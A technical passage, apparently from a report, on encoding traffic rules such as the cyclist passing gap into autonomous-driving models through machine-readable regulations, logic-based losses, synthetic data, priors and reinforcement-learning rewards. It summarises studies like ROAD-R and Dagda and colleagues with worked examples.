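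Suppose the requirement is that the car never endangers a cyclist, and the driving model is trained with the rule that it must leave at least 1.5 m when passing one. If the car keeps 1.5 m but still endangers cyclists, the rule is probably incomplete or wrongly formalised. If it often passes at 1.2 m, the training did not teach the model the rule. If a model trained without the rule already meets the requirement, the rule was not relevant.

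This test helps engineers decide which rules are worth the effort of training, but a rule's relevance in this sense is separate from its legal force. A driver must keep 1.5 m even where 1.3 m would endanger nobody, so a monitor needs the rule whatever the test result. The procedure can reveal a wrong formula only if the requirement is right. Grundt and colleagues state that knowledge in their framework does not have to be true. If engineers took both the requirement and the rule from the same misreading of the law, the model could still pass.

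### Official machine-readable regulation

Developers would have less to check if authorities published the rules in a form that cars could use directly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a series of documents for this, called "management of electronic traffic regulations" (METR). METR is meant to give users trustworthy, authoritative and machine-interpretable rules for a particular place. According to the ISO vocabulary for the series, these rules include fixed and variable speed limits and traffic signals.

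METR covers how rules get from the authority to the vehicle. A draft of Part 3 of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025) assigns responsibilities to rule makers, users, implementers and auditors, and lists variables such as how often catalogues are updated. The draft places the content of the rules and their application outside the scope of the standards. A car could therefore verify that a rule came from the right authority but would still need someone else to define "sufficient" distance in measurable terms.

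The series is unfinished. ISO published the operational concept as a technical report in October 2025 and Part 3 as a technical specification the same year. Part 4, which covers requirements for the systems that create, distribute and use the rules and handle discrepancies, was still a draft in the approval phase according to a June 2026 copy of its ISO page.

The United Kingdom is further along in publishing traffic rules as data, though it covers a narrower set. British traffic authorities set speed limits, parking restrictions and one-way streets on particular roads through traffic regulation orders, which are usually on paper. They can now also publish these orders in a central database as digital traffic regulation orders (D-TROs). The government guidance *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) names automated vehicles as one use of the data and describes a D-TRO as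 a digital extract of the order that is not itself a legal document. If an authority mistyped a speed limit in the database, the limit in the original order would presumably still apply.

Publication is not yet compulsory in England. The service entered its public test phase in October 2025 (Huseyin, 2025, *Digital TRO project enters 'beta phase'*), but the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* says the duty to publish depends on further legislation. On 29 September 2026, AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* stated that the necessary regulations had yet to go before Parliament and that councils would then have about 12 weeks to put new orders into the digital format. AppyWay sells software for this purpose, so it benefits if councils feel the matter is urgent, but the delay is well documented. TransportXtra's *Open letter calls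 for certainty on D-TROs* quotes a signatory who complained that the expected date had slipped from July 2025 towards 2026.

The coalition behind that letter also claims, too strongly, that automated vehicles cannot interpret and comply with the rules of the road without machine-readable regulations. Cars can read many restrictions from signs, as people do, and even a complete set of D-TROs would not contain the general duties that apply on every road.

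In 2019, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) began work on a prototype database of traffic regulations. It then set out to show in a simulator how an automated driving system could process the stored laws and change its behaviour accordingly. The two use cases were turning right on red and using the left lane of a freeway (Garrett, Ma and Monteiro, 2024, *ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook*). Turning right on red is a good test because it is often permitted without a sign, so a car cannot learn the rule by looking at the road.

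The prototype mainly catalogued regulations and traffic control devices for particular jurisdictions. Garrett and colleagues estimate that a specification for translating regulations into machine-interpretable form would be an order of magnitude more complex than one for a catalogue. They propose that agencies and industry form a working group, agree on a specification and hand it to a standards organisation. As of October 2024, agencies and industry had not begun to work together on a common specification.

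FHWA's experience with roadworks data suggests that publication alone will not be enough. Most state transport departments would not pay for data feeds until someone used them, and most potential users were waiting for more feeds. The federal government awarded 13 grants to break the deadlock. Even so, Garrett and colleagues report that drivers were not yet widely receiving warnings based on the data, mainly because its quality was poor.

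### A speed limit and a general duty

Publishing a speed limit is mostly a clerical task, because the authority that set the limit knows the number, the road and the hours, and the formula "speed ≤ 30 km/h" leaves little to interpret. Approving an executable version of a general duty, however, is a legal decision. If an authority accepted half a second as the threshold for hindering a vehicle with priority, it would be deciding what the law means, and a court might later reject that interpretation.

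No authority in the three programmes has approved an executable reading of a general duty, though one elsewhere may have. METR leaves out the content of rules, D-TROs contain restrictions for particular roads, and FHWA's work has not produced an agreed interpretation. Approving a vehicle is a separate decision. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) describes the authorisation process under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as determining whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, so an authorised car could contain formulas that no official has read.

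Incentives partly explain the gap. Garrett and colleagues observe that developers are increasingly interested in standard machine-readable interpretations, which would reduce their costs and possibly their liability. Regulators gain much less, since the law is valid as it stands. Garrett and colleagues also note that whoever manages regulatory data takes on some responsibility for its accuracy, although responsibility for interpretations may pass to the users. For now, then, a developer's own lawyers have to approve its interpretation of the law, and the developer bears the risk that a court disagrees.

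### Changing the gap from 1.5 m to 2 m

Suppose the German legislature raised the minimum gap to cyclists in towns from 1.5 m to 2 m, the minimum that already applies outside towns. The approval record would need a new version with a new legal source, a new start date and d = 2 m. If the amendment changed nothing else in the paragraph, the interpretation and the formula could stay the same.

This changes one number in the monitor. A manoeuvre with gaps of 1.8 m, 1.4 m and 1.6 m had a robustness of −0.1 m under the old rule and has −0.6 m under the new one. The lawyer has to relabel the test scenes with gaps between 1.5 m and 2 m, such as the one at 1.6 m in a town, and the program has to run them all again. The monitor also needs the old version to check drives from before the start date.

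The consistency check needs repeating too. With a 2 m wide car and a handlebar 1.1 m from the kerb, a lawful pass now needs 5.1 m of road width instead of 4.6 m. On a street with 4.8 m between the kerb and a solid centre line, the car could previously overtake but now has to stay behind. Following a cyclist at 18 km/h for 500 m takes 100 seconds, compared with 36 seconds at 50 km/h, so the wider gap will conflict more often with any rule that rewards progress.

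A planner trained by imitation is much harder to update because the old gap is encoded across its weights. If the lawful passes in its training data averaged 1.8 m, a model that reproduces this average met the old minimum of 1.5 m but falls short of the new minimum of 2 m. The developer has to remove every recorded town pass below 2 m. The remaining passes will come mostly from wide roads, so the developer probably also needs new recordings of cars staying behind cyclists on narrow ones. A planner trained by reinforcement learning needs a new threshold in its reward instead of new recordings, but it must also be retrained.

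Grundt and colleagues warn that retraining may cause a model to lose earlier knowledge if the new data differs enough from the old. One common remedy they mention penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Another, replay, regularly mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new data. Both could work against the amendment. The penalty may protect the weights that produce the 1.8 m gap, and replay brings back unlawful passes unless the developer also filters the stored examples. After retraining, the developer therefore has to test the model on all its rules, including those unrelated to cyclists.

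Grundt and colleagues also allow for models that receive knowledge as an input. If a planner takes the required gap as an input and has trained with values from 1 m to 2.5 m, the developer may be able to enter 2 m without retraining the planner, but still has to run the tests.

Otherwise, the new law may take effect before the new model is ready. The developer could then give the shield the 2 m threshold and keep the old planner in the meantime. The planner would keep proposing passes at about 1.8 m, which the shield would reject. Unless the shield can also widen the path, the car would trail cyclists even on roads with enough room for a lawful pass.

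## Training models with rules as losses, data and priors

Developers have to bring the rule into training if they want a planner to propose lawful passes itself, instead of relying on a shield to reject unlawful ones. They can penalise the model for breaking the rule, give it synthetic lawful trajectories to imitate, or train it on the rule before training it on recorded driving.

Neural networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad their outputs are. The training program computes the gradient, which indicates how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A formula that is only true or false provides no such direction. Gaps of 1.0 m and 1.4 m to a cyclist both violate the minimum-distance rule, so widening the gap from one to the other would not change the loss. Developers therefore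 have to turn the rule into a number that changes gradually with the gap.

### Penalising impossible detections

A perception model draws a bounding box around each object in the camera image and assigns a probability to each possible label. Suppose it gives one box a probability of 0.9 for "traffic light" and 0.6 for "turning left". The labels cannot both be right, because a traffic light cannot turn left. The constraint is ¬(traffic_light ∧ turning_left), so the penalty should be larger when the model gives both labels high probabilities.

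A t-norm does this by extending "and" to numbers between 0 and 1. All t-norms agree when both inputs are 0 or 1, but they differ in between. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, compare the three most common ones. The last two columns show how fast the penalty falls when the model lowers one of the two probabilities:

| T-norm | Penalty for a and b | Penalty for 0.9 and 0.6 | Lowering "traffic light" | Lowering "turning left" |
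|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | a · b | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The penalties are similar, but they train the model differently. The Gödel t-norm lowers the probability of only the less likely label, here "turning left". The Łukasiewicz t-norm lowers both probabilities equally and stops once they add up to 1. The product t-norm also lowers both, but it lowers the smaller one faster. None of them identifies which label is wrong, so if the object really is a car turning left, the Gödel penalty lowers the probability of the correct label. On labelled images, the ordinary loss counteracts this because it compares the output with the correct labels.

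### ROAD-R and ROAD-Waymo

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested such penalties on 22 videos from Oxford, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had described every bounding box using a set of 41 labels for road users, traffic lights, actions and locations. *ROAD-R* adds 243 constraints on these labels, of which 214 exclude a pair, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Most of the others specify who can do what, for example that only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross. Together, the constraints reduce the possible label combinations from 2.2 trillion to about five million.

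Six detection models trained without the constraints violated at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions. The share depended on the threshold above which a label counts as predicted, and reached 99% at 0.9. Many of these violations were probably missing labels. One constraint requires every box to be labelled as a road user or traffic light, and another requires a location label for everything except traffic lights. A box without any labels breaks exactly these two, and most predictions broke about two constraints. But all six models also sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green, and a car cannot apply a traffic-light rule to such a prediction.

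Giunchiglia and colleagues then added the penalties for all constraints to the loss, with a weight of 1, 10 or 100. They measured accuracy as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding the right boxes with the right labels. With the best t-norm for each model, accuracy rose by between 0.12 and 1.38 points. One of the strongest models improved from 30.78 to 31.78. This comparison favours the constraints, because each model had nine attempts with them (three t-norms with three weights each) and only one without. Across all 18 combinations of model and t-norm, each with its best weight, accuracy rose in 11, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 1.

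The penalties never significantly reduced the number of predictions that violated a constraint. A penalty can fall without removing the violation. For example, if training lowers a traffic light's score for "turning left" from 0.6 to 0.52, the model still predicts at a threshold of 0.5 that the light is turning left. Only the variants that also corrected the final output satisfied every constraint.

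The ordinary way to compute these penalties needs too much memory for a detection model. With 55,000 candidate boxes per frame, ten frames, 200 constraints and 50 labels, each table of all combinations takes about 20 GiB. The calculation needs five such tables, which together exceed the 80 GiB available on the largest graphics processors at the time. Most of each table is empty because most constraints involve only two labels. Stoian and colleagues therefore process one label at a time and update only the constraints that contain it, which keeps memory use below 25 GiB.

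They also varied how much of the labelled data the model could use:

| Labelled data used | No constraints | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

The constraints helped most when labels were scarce, adding up to 3.95 points when 20% of the data was labelled. The smaller differences are harder to interpret. With the Gödel t-norm, accuracy fell by more than two points when the share of labelled data rose from 75% to 100%. More data should not make a model worse, so the results were probably also affected by the training settings, which differed between the rows.

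The penalty depends only on the model's own outputs, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. In the 10% setting, Stoian and colleagues added as much unlabelled data as there was labelled data and applied the penalty only after a warm-up phase. The model trained with the product t-norm then reached 27.24, 2.75 points more than the model trained without constraints or unlabelled data.

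*ROAD-Waymo* (Khan, Teeti and colleagues, 2024) adapted the constraints to a much larger dataset of 198,000 frames from US cities. On the test data, the Gödel penalty raised the detection score for locations from 15.72 to 16.89 but lowered the score for actions from 16.00 to 15.66. Training with the 251 constraints took about 2.75 times as long as training without them. Khan and colleagues suggest that the method also reduces the risk of predictions that violate safety requirements, but their results only measure accuracy, and the earlier experiments on ROAD-R found no significant reduction.

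The constraints were more clearly useful for checking the training data. Before training any model, Khan and colleagues checked the human annotations against the constraints, sent every violation back to the annotators and repeated this four times until none remained. They corrected the annotations of 6,276 of the roughly 54,000 tracked objects in the dataset.

### Common sense and law

Few of these constraints concern the traffic code. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only constraints that every annotation in the dataset satisfied, so they left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people also cross elsewhere. This was the right choice, because a perception model has to detect what happens whether or not it is lawful. A model penalised for detecting pedestrians who cross away from a crossing would learn to detect fewer of them.

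Some constraints reflect how the annotators used the labels rather than how traffic works. One rules out a braking cyclist, presumably because the label "brake" refers to lit brake lights. Another rules out red and amber together on the same traffic light, although British lights show both before they turn green. A model trained with this constraint would learn to report only one of the two colours, and if it reported amber alone, the car would apply the wrong traffic-light rule. A legal reviewer should also check the constraints on perception, at least those on signals and signs.

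Regulations on road equipment, such as the German lane-marking specifications in KI Wissen's ontology, are a better source of perception constraints than rules of conduct, because road authorities presumably follow them more reliably than pedestrians keep to crossings. Roadworks can cause exceptions.

### A penalty on the planned path

A rule of conduct can be applied to the car's own planned trajectory. The penalty can use robustness, the number that indicates by how much a trajectory keeps or breaks a rule. The car that passed a cyclist with gaps of 1.8 m, 1.4 m and 1.6 m had a robustness ρ of −0.1 m. Reversing the sign turns this into a penalty, and a cut-off at zero ensures that lawful trajectories cost nothing:

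penalty = max(0, −ρ) = 0.1 m

Suppose the three gaps belong to three waypoints of a planned path, and the second waypoint has the smallest margin. Robustness is the smallest of the three margins, so widening the second gap by 1 cm lowers the penalty by 1 cm, while widening the first or third changes nothing. The second waypoint therefore receives the entire gradient. Backpropagation then adjusts the network weights that placed this waypoint. The same weights also place waypoints in other scenes, so the correction can carry over to them.

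The penalty usually competes with an imitation loss. Suppose that drivers left a cyclist 1.4 m on average in one kind of scene and that the planner minimises

(g − 1.4)² + λ · max(0, 1.5 − g)

where g is the planned gap in metres and λ is the weight of the rule. As long as the gap is below 1.5 m, the minimum is at g = 1.4 + λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the planner learns to leave 1.45 m, which is still unlawful in a town. It takes λ = 0.2 to reach 1.5 m. On a street where drivers leave only 1.1 m, that weight produces a gap of 1.2 m, and the developer would need λ = 0.8. The rule thus needs the most weight where the recorded driving is worst. Simply choosing a huge weight is risky because the rule can then crowd out everything else the model has to learn. In the ROAD-R experiments, the largest weight never gave the best accuracy.

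The "if" part of a rule can also misdirect the gradient. If an engineer defines overtaking by lengthwise overlap, a small overlap, rather than the gap, can determine the robustness. Training then moves the waypoint back along the road until the overlap disappears, without changing the unlawful gap. Treating overtaking as either true or false avoids this.

A third difficulty is the spacing of the waypoints. A car 4.5 m long, travelling 30 km/h faster than a bicycle 1.8 m long, is alongside it for 0.76 seconds. With a waypoint every half second, only one or two fall within that time, and the car may come closest to the cyclist between waypoints.

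### Smoothing the worst moment

If a planned path stays at 1.4 m for ten waypoints, a gradient that acts on one waypoint at a time can make learning slow and uneven. Developers therefore often replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, use

min_γ(a, b) = −γ · ln( e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ) )

where γ controls the amount of smoothing. The table applies this to the margins of the three waypoints, +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1 m:

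| γ | Robustness | Share of gradient at 1.8 m | At 1.4 m | At 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact minimum) | −0.10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | −0.48 | 21.2% | 47.2% | 31.6% |

More smoothing spreads the gradient over more waypoints but makes the robustness value less accurate. The smooth minimum is always lower than the true one, and the error grows with the number of waypoints. If a car keeps a distance of 1.7 m at all 20 waypoints of a pass, its true robustness is +0.2 m. With γ = 0.1, the smoothed value is −0.1 m, the same as the true robustness of a car that passes 10 cm too close.

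For "or" and "eventually", which use a maximum, the error has the opposite sign. For example, a rule may require a car either to stay on its side of a solid line or to have enough clear road to pass a stalled vehicle. If the car misses each alternative by 5 cm, the true robustness is −0.05 m, but with γ = 0.1 the smoothed value is +0.02 m, so the violation would count as lawful in training. Developers can train with the smoothed value but should evaluate the result with the exact one.

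Chevallier and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that their robustness measure has the correct sign in the limit as γ approaches zero. They also proved that the program computes the gradient correctly when γ is positive, and they generated its code automatically from the verified definitions. The proofs rule out programming errors in the loss, but a developer who trains with γ = 0.1 can still get the wrong sign, as the two examples show.

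GradSTL also handles measurements taken at irregular intervals. Earlier tools, including STLCG and its successor STLCG++, record the minimum and maximum operations in a computation graph and backpropagate gradients through it. According to Chevallier and colleagues, both assume evenly spaced samples. Missing samples can then distort a rule's time limit. For example, the motorway rule allows three seconds after a cut-in. If a program counts these as 30 samples at 0.1-second intervals and the sensors drop every second sample, the car gets six seconds. GradSTL instead subtracts the elapsed time from the limit at each sample.

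In the main demonstration, a medical robot in a single room has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient and return to its dock, without hitting furniture or exceeding a speed limit. The program started with straight lines between these places and adjusted the path 500 times until it satisfied the formula. This shows the gradient works for a complicated rule. However, the program corrected one path in a known room, whereas a planner has to produce lawful paths in scenes it was not trained on.

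### Rule-satisfying training data

Developers can also use the gradient of a rule to produce lawful examples for a model to imitate. Meng and Fan (2025), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, did this with nuScenes. Their aim was to generate varied, rule-compliant behaviour for vehicles in simulators. They worked in four steps:

1. They wrote STL rules for speed, distance to other vehicles, and position and heading in the lane. A student spent four days labelling which recordings showed lane keeping and which showed a lane change to the left or right.
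2. They set the thresholds separately for each recording so that the recorded driver just satisfied the rules.
3. For each of 11,763 training scenes, they generated 64 trajectories for each of the three manoeuvres, about 2.3 million in total. A program started from random steering and acceleration and adjusted them to remove rule violations.
4. They trained a diffusion model on the result. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a trajectory remains. A second network then corrects trajectories that break a rule.

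Because of the second step, the rules do not represent the law. If a recorded driver drove at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the rule's speed limit became 60 km/h. This is reasonable for a simulator, which needs drivers who behave like real ones. To train a car's own planner, a developer would have to use the posted limit and other approved thresholds instead.

Meng and Fan tested several models on 5,042 scenes not used for training. The VAE (variational autoencoder) in the table is another type of model that generates trajectories.

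| Method | Synthetic data | Trajectories that satisfy the rules |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | no | 7.7% |
| VAE | yes | 1.8% |
| VAE with a loss for rule violations | yes | 33.5% |
| Diffusion model | no | 7.8% |
| Diffusion model | yes | 5.0% |
| Diffusion model with correction network | yes | 44.2% |
| Same, correction network trained directly on robustness | yes | 57.3% |

Synthetic data alone made the models' trajectories more varied, but a smaller share of them satisfied the rules. The data may be part of the reason, since the optimisation method that generated it satisfied the rules in only 74.6% of cases in the same test. Explicit penalties and corrections produced the large improvements. Adding a loss for rule violations to the VAE raised compliance from 1.8% to 33.5%.

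Meng and Fan also added guidance, which uses the robustness gradient while the model generates a trajectory. This raised their main model's compliance from 44.2% to 54.4%. In 26 difficult driving simulations, this version collided twice and the plain diffusion model three times, too small a difference to show that it is safer.

The study does not cover pedestrians or cyclists. A developer could extend the method to cyclists by taking a recorded pass at 1.4 m and shifting the car's path until the gap is at least 1.5 m. But the other vehicles would still move as recorded. If the wider path leads into the oncoming lane, an oncoming driver who would have braked in reality keeps going, and the example may become useless or dangerous to imitate.

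### Rules as a prior

Rules can also shape a model before it learns from recorded behaviour. *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction* (Schlauch, 2022) develops this method for predicting the movements of other road users and tests it with knowledge of the drivable area. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) describes how to use the method with traffic rules. Schlauch worked at Humboldt-Universität in Berlin and at Continental, the company that led KI Wissen.

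The predictor chooses from a fixed set of typical paths, called anchor trajectories. Suppose a car approaches a red light and the anchors are stopping at the line, driving straight on and turning left. A program that evaluates the red-light rule labels the first path as compliant and the other two as non-compliant. The predictor first learns these labels. The program can label any number of scenes, including rare ones, without recordings of how drivers behaved in them.

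The result of this training becomes the prior for the next stage, in which the model learns from recordings. A prior specifies a likely value for each weight of the network and how strongly to hold the weight near that value. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean w₀ and standard deviation σ, it adds a penalty of (w − w₀)²/(2σ²) for each weight w. Moving a weight by 0.5 from w₀ adds a penalty of 12.5 if σ is 0.1, but only 0.125 if σ is 1. The model can therefore retain the weights that the rule training determined precisely and adapt the others to the recordings. Ordinary transfer learning, which trains a model on one task after another, has no such penalty and may erase what the model learned from the rules or let the rules bias it too strongly.

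Developers can teach the rules all at once, which gives a "unified" prior, or one after another, which gives a "chained" prior that they can reuse. The order of a chain would matter when the law changes. If the last of three rules changes, the developer can continue from the prior trained on the first two, but if the first rule changes, the developer has to repeat all three stages. In both cases, the developer also has to repeat the training on recordings.

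Schlauch reports that the method performed better than common alternatives, including those with built-in knowledge and those without. Staying on the drivable area is an easier test than most traffic rules, because drivers seldom leave the road but often speed or follow too closely. When recordings contradict a rule encoded as a prior, they gradually outweigh it. That suits a predictor, which should learn how people actually drive. In a planner, however, enough recordings of passes at 1.1 m could override a prior that favours 1.5 m.

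### Low loss and new scenes

A penalty, synthetic data and a prior affect the model only during training, and nothing in the finished network checks the rule once the car is on the road. Meng and Fan acknowledge that their model can violate the rules in unfamiliar scenes and that it offers no guarantees. Even their most compliant learned version, which was trained directly on robustness, broke the rules with 42.7% of its trajectories in the test scenes.

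An average penalty can also hide serious violations in the training scenes themselves. If a planner passes 990 cyclists lawfully and 10 at 1.0 m, half a metre too close, its average penalty is 5 mm. A developer who looks only at this average could mistake it for a rounding error.

The loss may even fall without the car following the rule any better. Suppose a developer trains perception and planning together with the rule "if there is a cyclist, leave 1.5 m". The model gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.6 and "gap too small" 0.9. Under the Gödel t-norm, the penalty is 0.6 and the entire gradient acts on "cyclist", the less probable of the two. Training would reduce the penalty by making the model less likely to detect the cyclist, while the car would pass just as closely. Stoian and colleagues refer to research on a related problem, in which models satisfy a constraint in the easiest way.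 To avoid this, the developer can take the cyclist's position from the annotations or stop the penalty from changing the perception weights.

Testing on new scenes gives better evidence of compliance than the training loss does, but neither guarantees it. If a planner overtakes 10,000 randomly chosen cyclists without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.03% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that overtakes 1,000 cyclists a day would commit about two violations a week. This calculation assumes that the roads and cyclists resemble those in the test.

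### Other drivers who break the law

Training a planner to obey the law makes sense because the car controls its own behaviour, but training a predictor to predict lawful behaviour from others can be dangerous. A predictor built on the assumption that all drivers keep the safe distance given by Maierhofer and colleagues' formula would be wrong about more than a third of the vehicles in their motorway recordings.

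The harm is greatest with rare but serious violations. Suppose that 1% of drivers who approach a certain traffic light on red run it. All of these drivers are still travelling at full speed 20 m before the line, as are 5% of those who will stop. When the automated vehicle detects a car that has not slowed down by then, the probability that it will run the light is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

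If rule-based training had lowered the predictor's initial estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the same calculation would give a risk of 2%. A planner that waits whenever the risk exceeds 5% would wait if the initial estimate were 1%, but drive into the junction if it were 0.1%.

A strong prior can cause this error, and a direct penalty on unlawful predictions can make it worse, because it increases the loss even when the model correctly predicts that a driver will run the light. With a prior, enough recordings of violators can still correct the model. Developers can also override the rule when a car is physically unlikely to be able to obey it. A car travelling at 50 km/h that is 10 m from the line would have to brake at 9.6 m/s² to stop in time, which is close to the limit for most cars even on a dry road. The model should then predict that the car will cross the line.

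German law does not allow drivers to assume that everyone else will obey the rules. Section 3(2a) of the StVO requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help. A predictor that assigns almost no probability to a child running into the road would make this duty hard to fulfil.

Developers should therefore test predictors separately on recordings of people who break the law. Overall accuracy is of little use here because a model that always predicts a stop at the traffic light in the example is right 99% of the time but misses every driver who runs the light.

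## Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards

A formula that is only true or false can serve as a reward. The model tries several actions, a program scores each of them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the reward does not have to change gradually with the car's path, as a training loss does. The developer still has to decide how much each rule counts, and the model learns to satisfy the formula as written, even where the formula is wrong.

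### Scoring an action against the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a vision-language-action model in this way. The model takes a camera image and text containing the car's speed, other measurements and a navigation instruction, and outputs a throttle value between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1.

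The model first learned by imitation from about 20,000 images recorded in the driving simulator CARLA. The expert it imitated was an automated program that followed a route and reacted to red lights and to obstacles ahead. Reinforcement learning came second. For each image, the training program drew four candidate actions at random around the model's own output and scored them in four steps:

1. A separate vision-language model, which stayed unchanged throughout, turned the image into predicates, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is crossing.
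2. PyReason, a program for logical inference, worked out which rules applied and with which thresholds.
3. A simple model of vehicle motion projected the car's position and speed a short time after the action.
4. Each applicable rule scored +1 if the projected car kept it and −1 if it did not. Rules that did not apply scored 0 and dropped out of the average.

The projection saves running the simulator for every candidate. Dagda and colleagues wrote three checks based on the UK Highway Code:

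| Rule | What the check requires |
|---|---|
| Speed (Rule 125) | Speed at or below the lowest of four thresholds, for road layout, other road users, weather and visibility |
| Following distance (Rule 126) | A gap of at least a base stopping distance times the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle |
| Road-user priority (Rules H1 and H2) | Slowing down for pedestrians at junctions where the car turns, for pedestrians and cyclists at certain crossings, and for pedestrians at crossings where the car's light is red |

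Rule 125 advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions, so the thresholds are the researchers' own interpretation. They also make a legal choice by applying only the larger factor to the following distance. If a wet road doubles the distance and fog multiplies it by 1.5, a base distance of 40 m becomes 80 m, whereas applying both factors would give 120 m.

### The cost of breaking a rule

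The reward for a candidate action a is

R = (sum of scores)/n + 0.05 · p/n − ‖a − a*‖²

where n is the number of rules that apply, p is the number the candidate keeps and a* is what the expert did. The last term is an imitation penalty that keeps the model close to the expert.

Suppose all three rules apply and the expert used a throttle of 0.5. A candidate with a throttle of 0.3 and the same steering follows two rules and breaks one. Its scores average 0.33, the bonus adds 0.03 and the squared deviation subtracts 0.04, so its reward is about 0.33. A candidate with no throttle follows all three rules, and its reward is 1 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.80. Training therefore favours the second candidate, although it is further from the expert's action.

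Because the formula averages over the active rules, breaking the only active rule lowers the reward by 2.05, but breaking one of three lowers it by only 0.68. A car that fails to yield at a crossing thus receives only a third of the penalty if it must also observe a speed threshold and a following distance, which makes no legal sense. With three active rules, copying the expert can even earn a higher reward than obeying the law, for example if the expert used full throttle where only a throttle below 0.17 is lawful. The formula also gives all rules the same weight, whereas a rulebook could rank yielding to pedestrians above keeping a following distance.

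Dagda and colleagues compared three training methods, which differ mainly in how they turn rewards into updates. Each method compares a candidate with the others for the same image. Suppose three candidates get a reward of 0.33 and one gets 0.80. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average, which gives +0.35 for the best candidate and −0.12 for the others. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.7 and −0.6. If all four candidates keep every rule and one scores 0.01 higher for imitation, GRPO still gives that candidate +1.7, as if it alone had obeyed the law. The third method, GDPO, rescales the rule and imitation scores separately.

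This may be why compliance with the yielding rule kept lapsing during training with GRPO and GDPO. With Dr. GRPO, violations of that rule fell almost to zero by the third pass through the data and stayed there. Dagda and colleagues also attribute this to the absence of a term that keeps the model close to its earlier version.

### Results on three rules

The test used about 3,600 simulator images not in the training data. Each score in the table is an average over the images where the rule applied and ranges from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always kept).

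| Measure | After imitation | After reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| All checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Road-user priority, score | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Speed, score | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Speed on icy roads, passed | 43.6% | 100% |
| Following distance, score | 0.75 | 0.80 |

After imitation learning, the model passed 92.9% of all checks but never slowed down when the priority rule required it. The published scores imply that this rule accounted for only about 1% of the checks, so failing every one lowered the overall pass rate by about one percentage point. A developer who looked only at that rate could have missed the failure.

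The overall rate does not distinguish the three training methods either. GRPO reached 97.3% and GDPO 97.4%, a smaller difference than the variation of about 0.5 points between training runs. Both scored lower on road-user priority, at 0.88.

Following distance barely improved. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on other vehicles and changing road conditions. The scoring method may also contribute. Suppose the gap is 5 m too short, both vehicles travel at the same speed and the projection covers one second. Braking at 4 m/s² widens the gap by only 2 m in that time, so all four candidates break the rule and receive −1. The comparison then doesn't favor braking. A robustness value would favor it, because braking cuts the shortfall from 5 m to 3 m.

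The model trained with Dr. GRPO complied best with the rules but was also the most hesitant. On straight stretches, it braked 38.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two methods, and accelerated 4% of the time instead of about 10%. The rules mostly reward slowing down, and the reward has no term for reaching the destination. Only the imitation penalty discourages unnecessary braking. The model's published output has a throttle value but no brake command, so it is unclear how the model brakes.

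### Whether the rules caused the improvement

Dagda and colleagues retrained the model with one rule at a time left out of the reward. They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. Their violation rates support this for the following distance, but hardly for the other two rules:

| Rules in the reward | Road-user priority violated | Speed violated | Following distance violated |
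|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without road-user priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

After imitation alone, the model broke the priority rule every time. With reinforcement learning, violations fell to 6.1% even when the reward left out that rule, if the table counts only images where the rule applied. Leaving out the speed rule instead was almost as harmful. Most of the improvement in yielding must therefore have come from something other than the priority rule.

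The speed rule, which sets a lower threshold when other road users are nearby, may explain some of the gain in compliance. The imitation penalty may also have contributed, by giving the model further practice in copying the expert. After the first stage, the model was still far from the expert, with an average throttle error of 47.4%, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 19.2%. Retraining with the imitation penalty and no rules would show whether the penalty had this effect, but the study does not include that test. The full reward still gave the best result, with no violations of the priority rule.

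### When the same evaluator trains and grades

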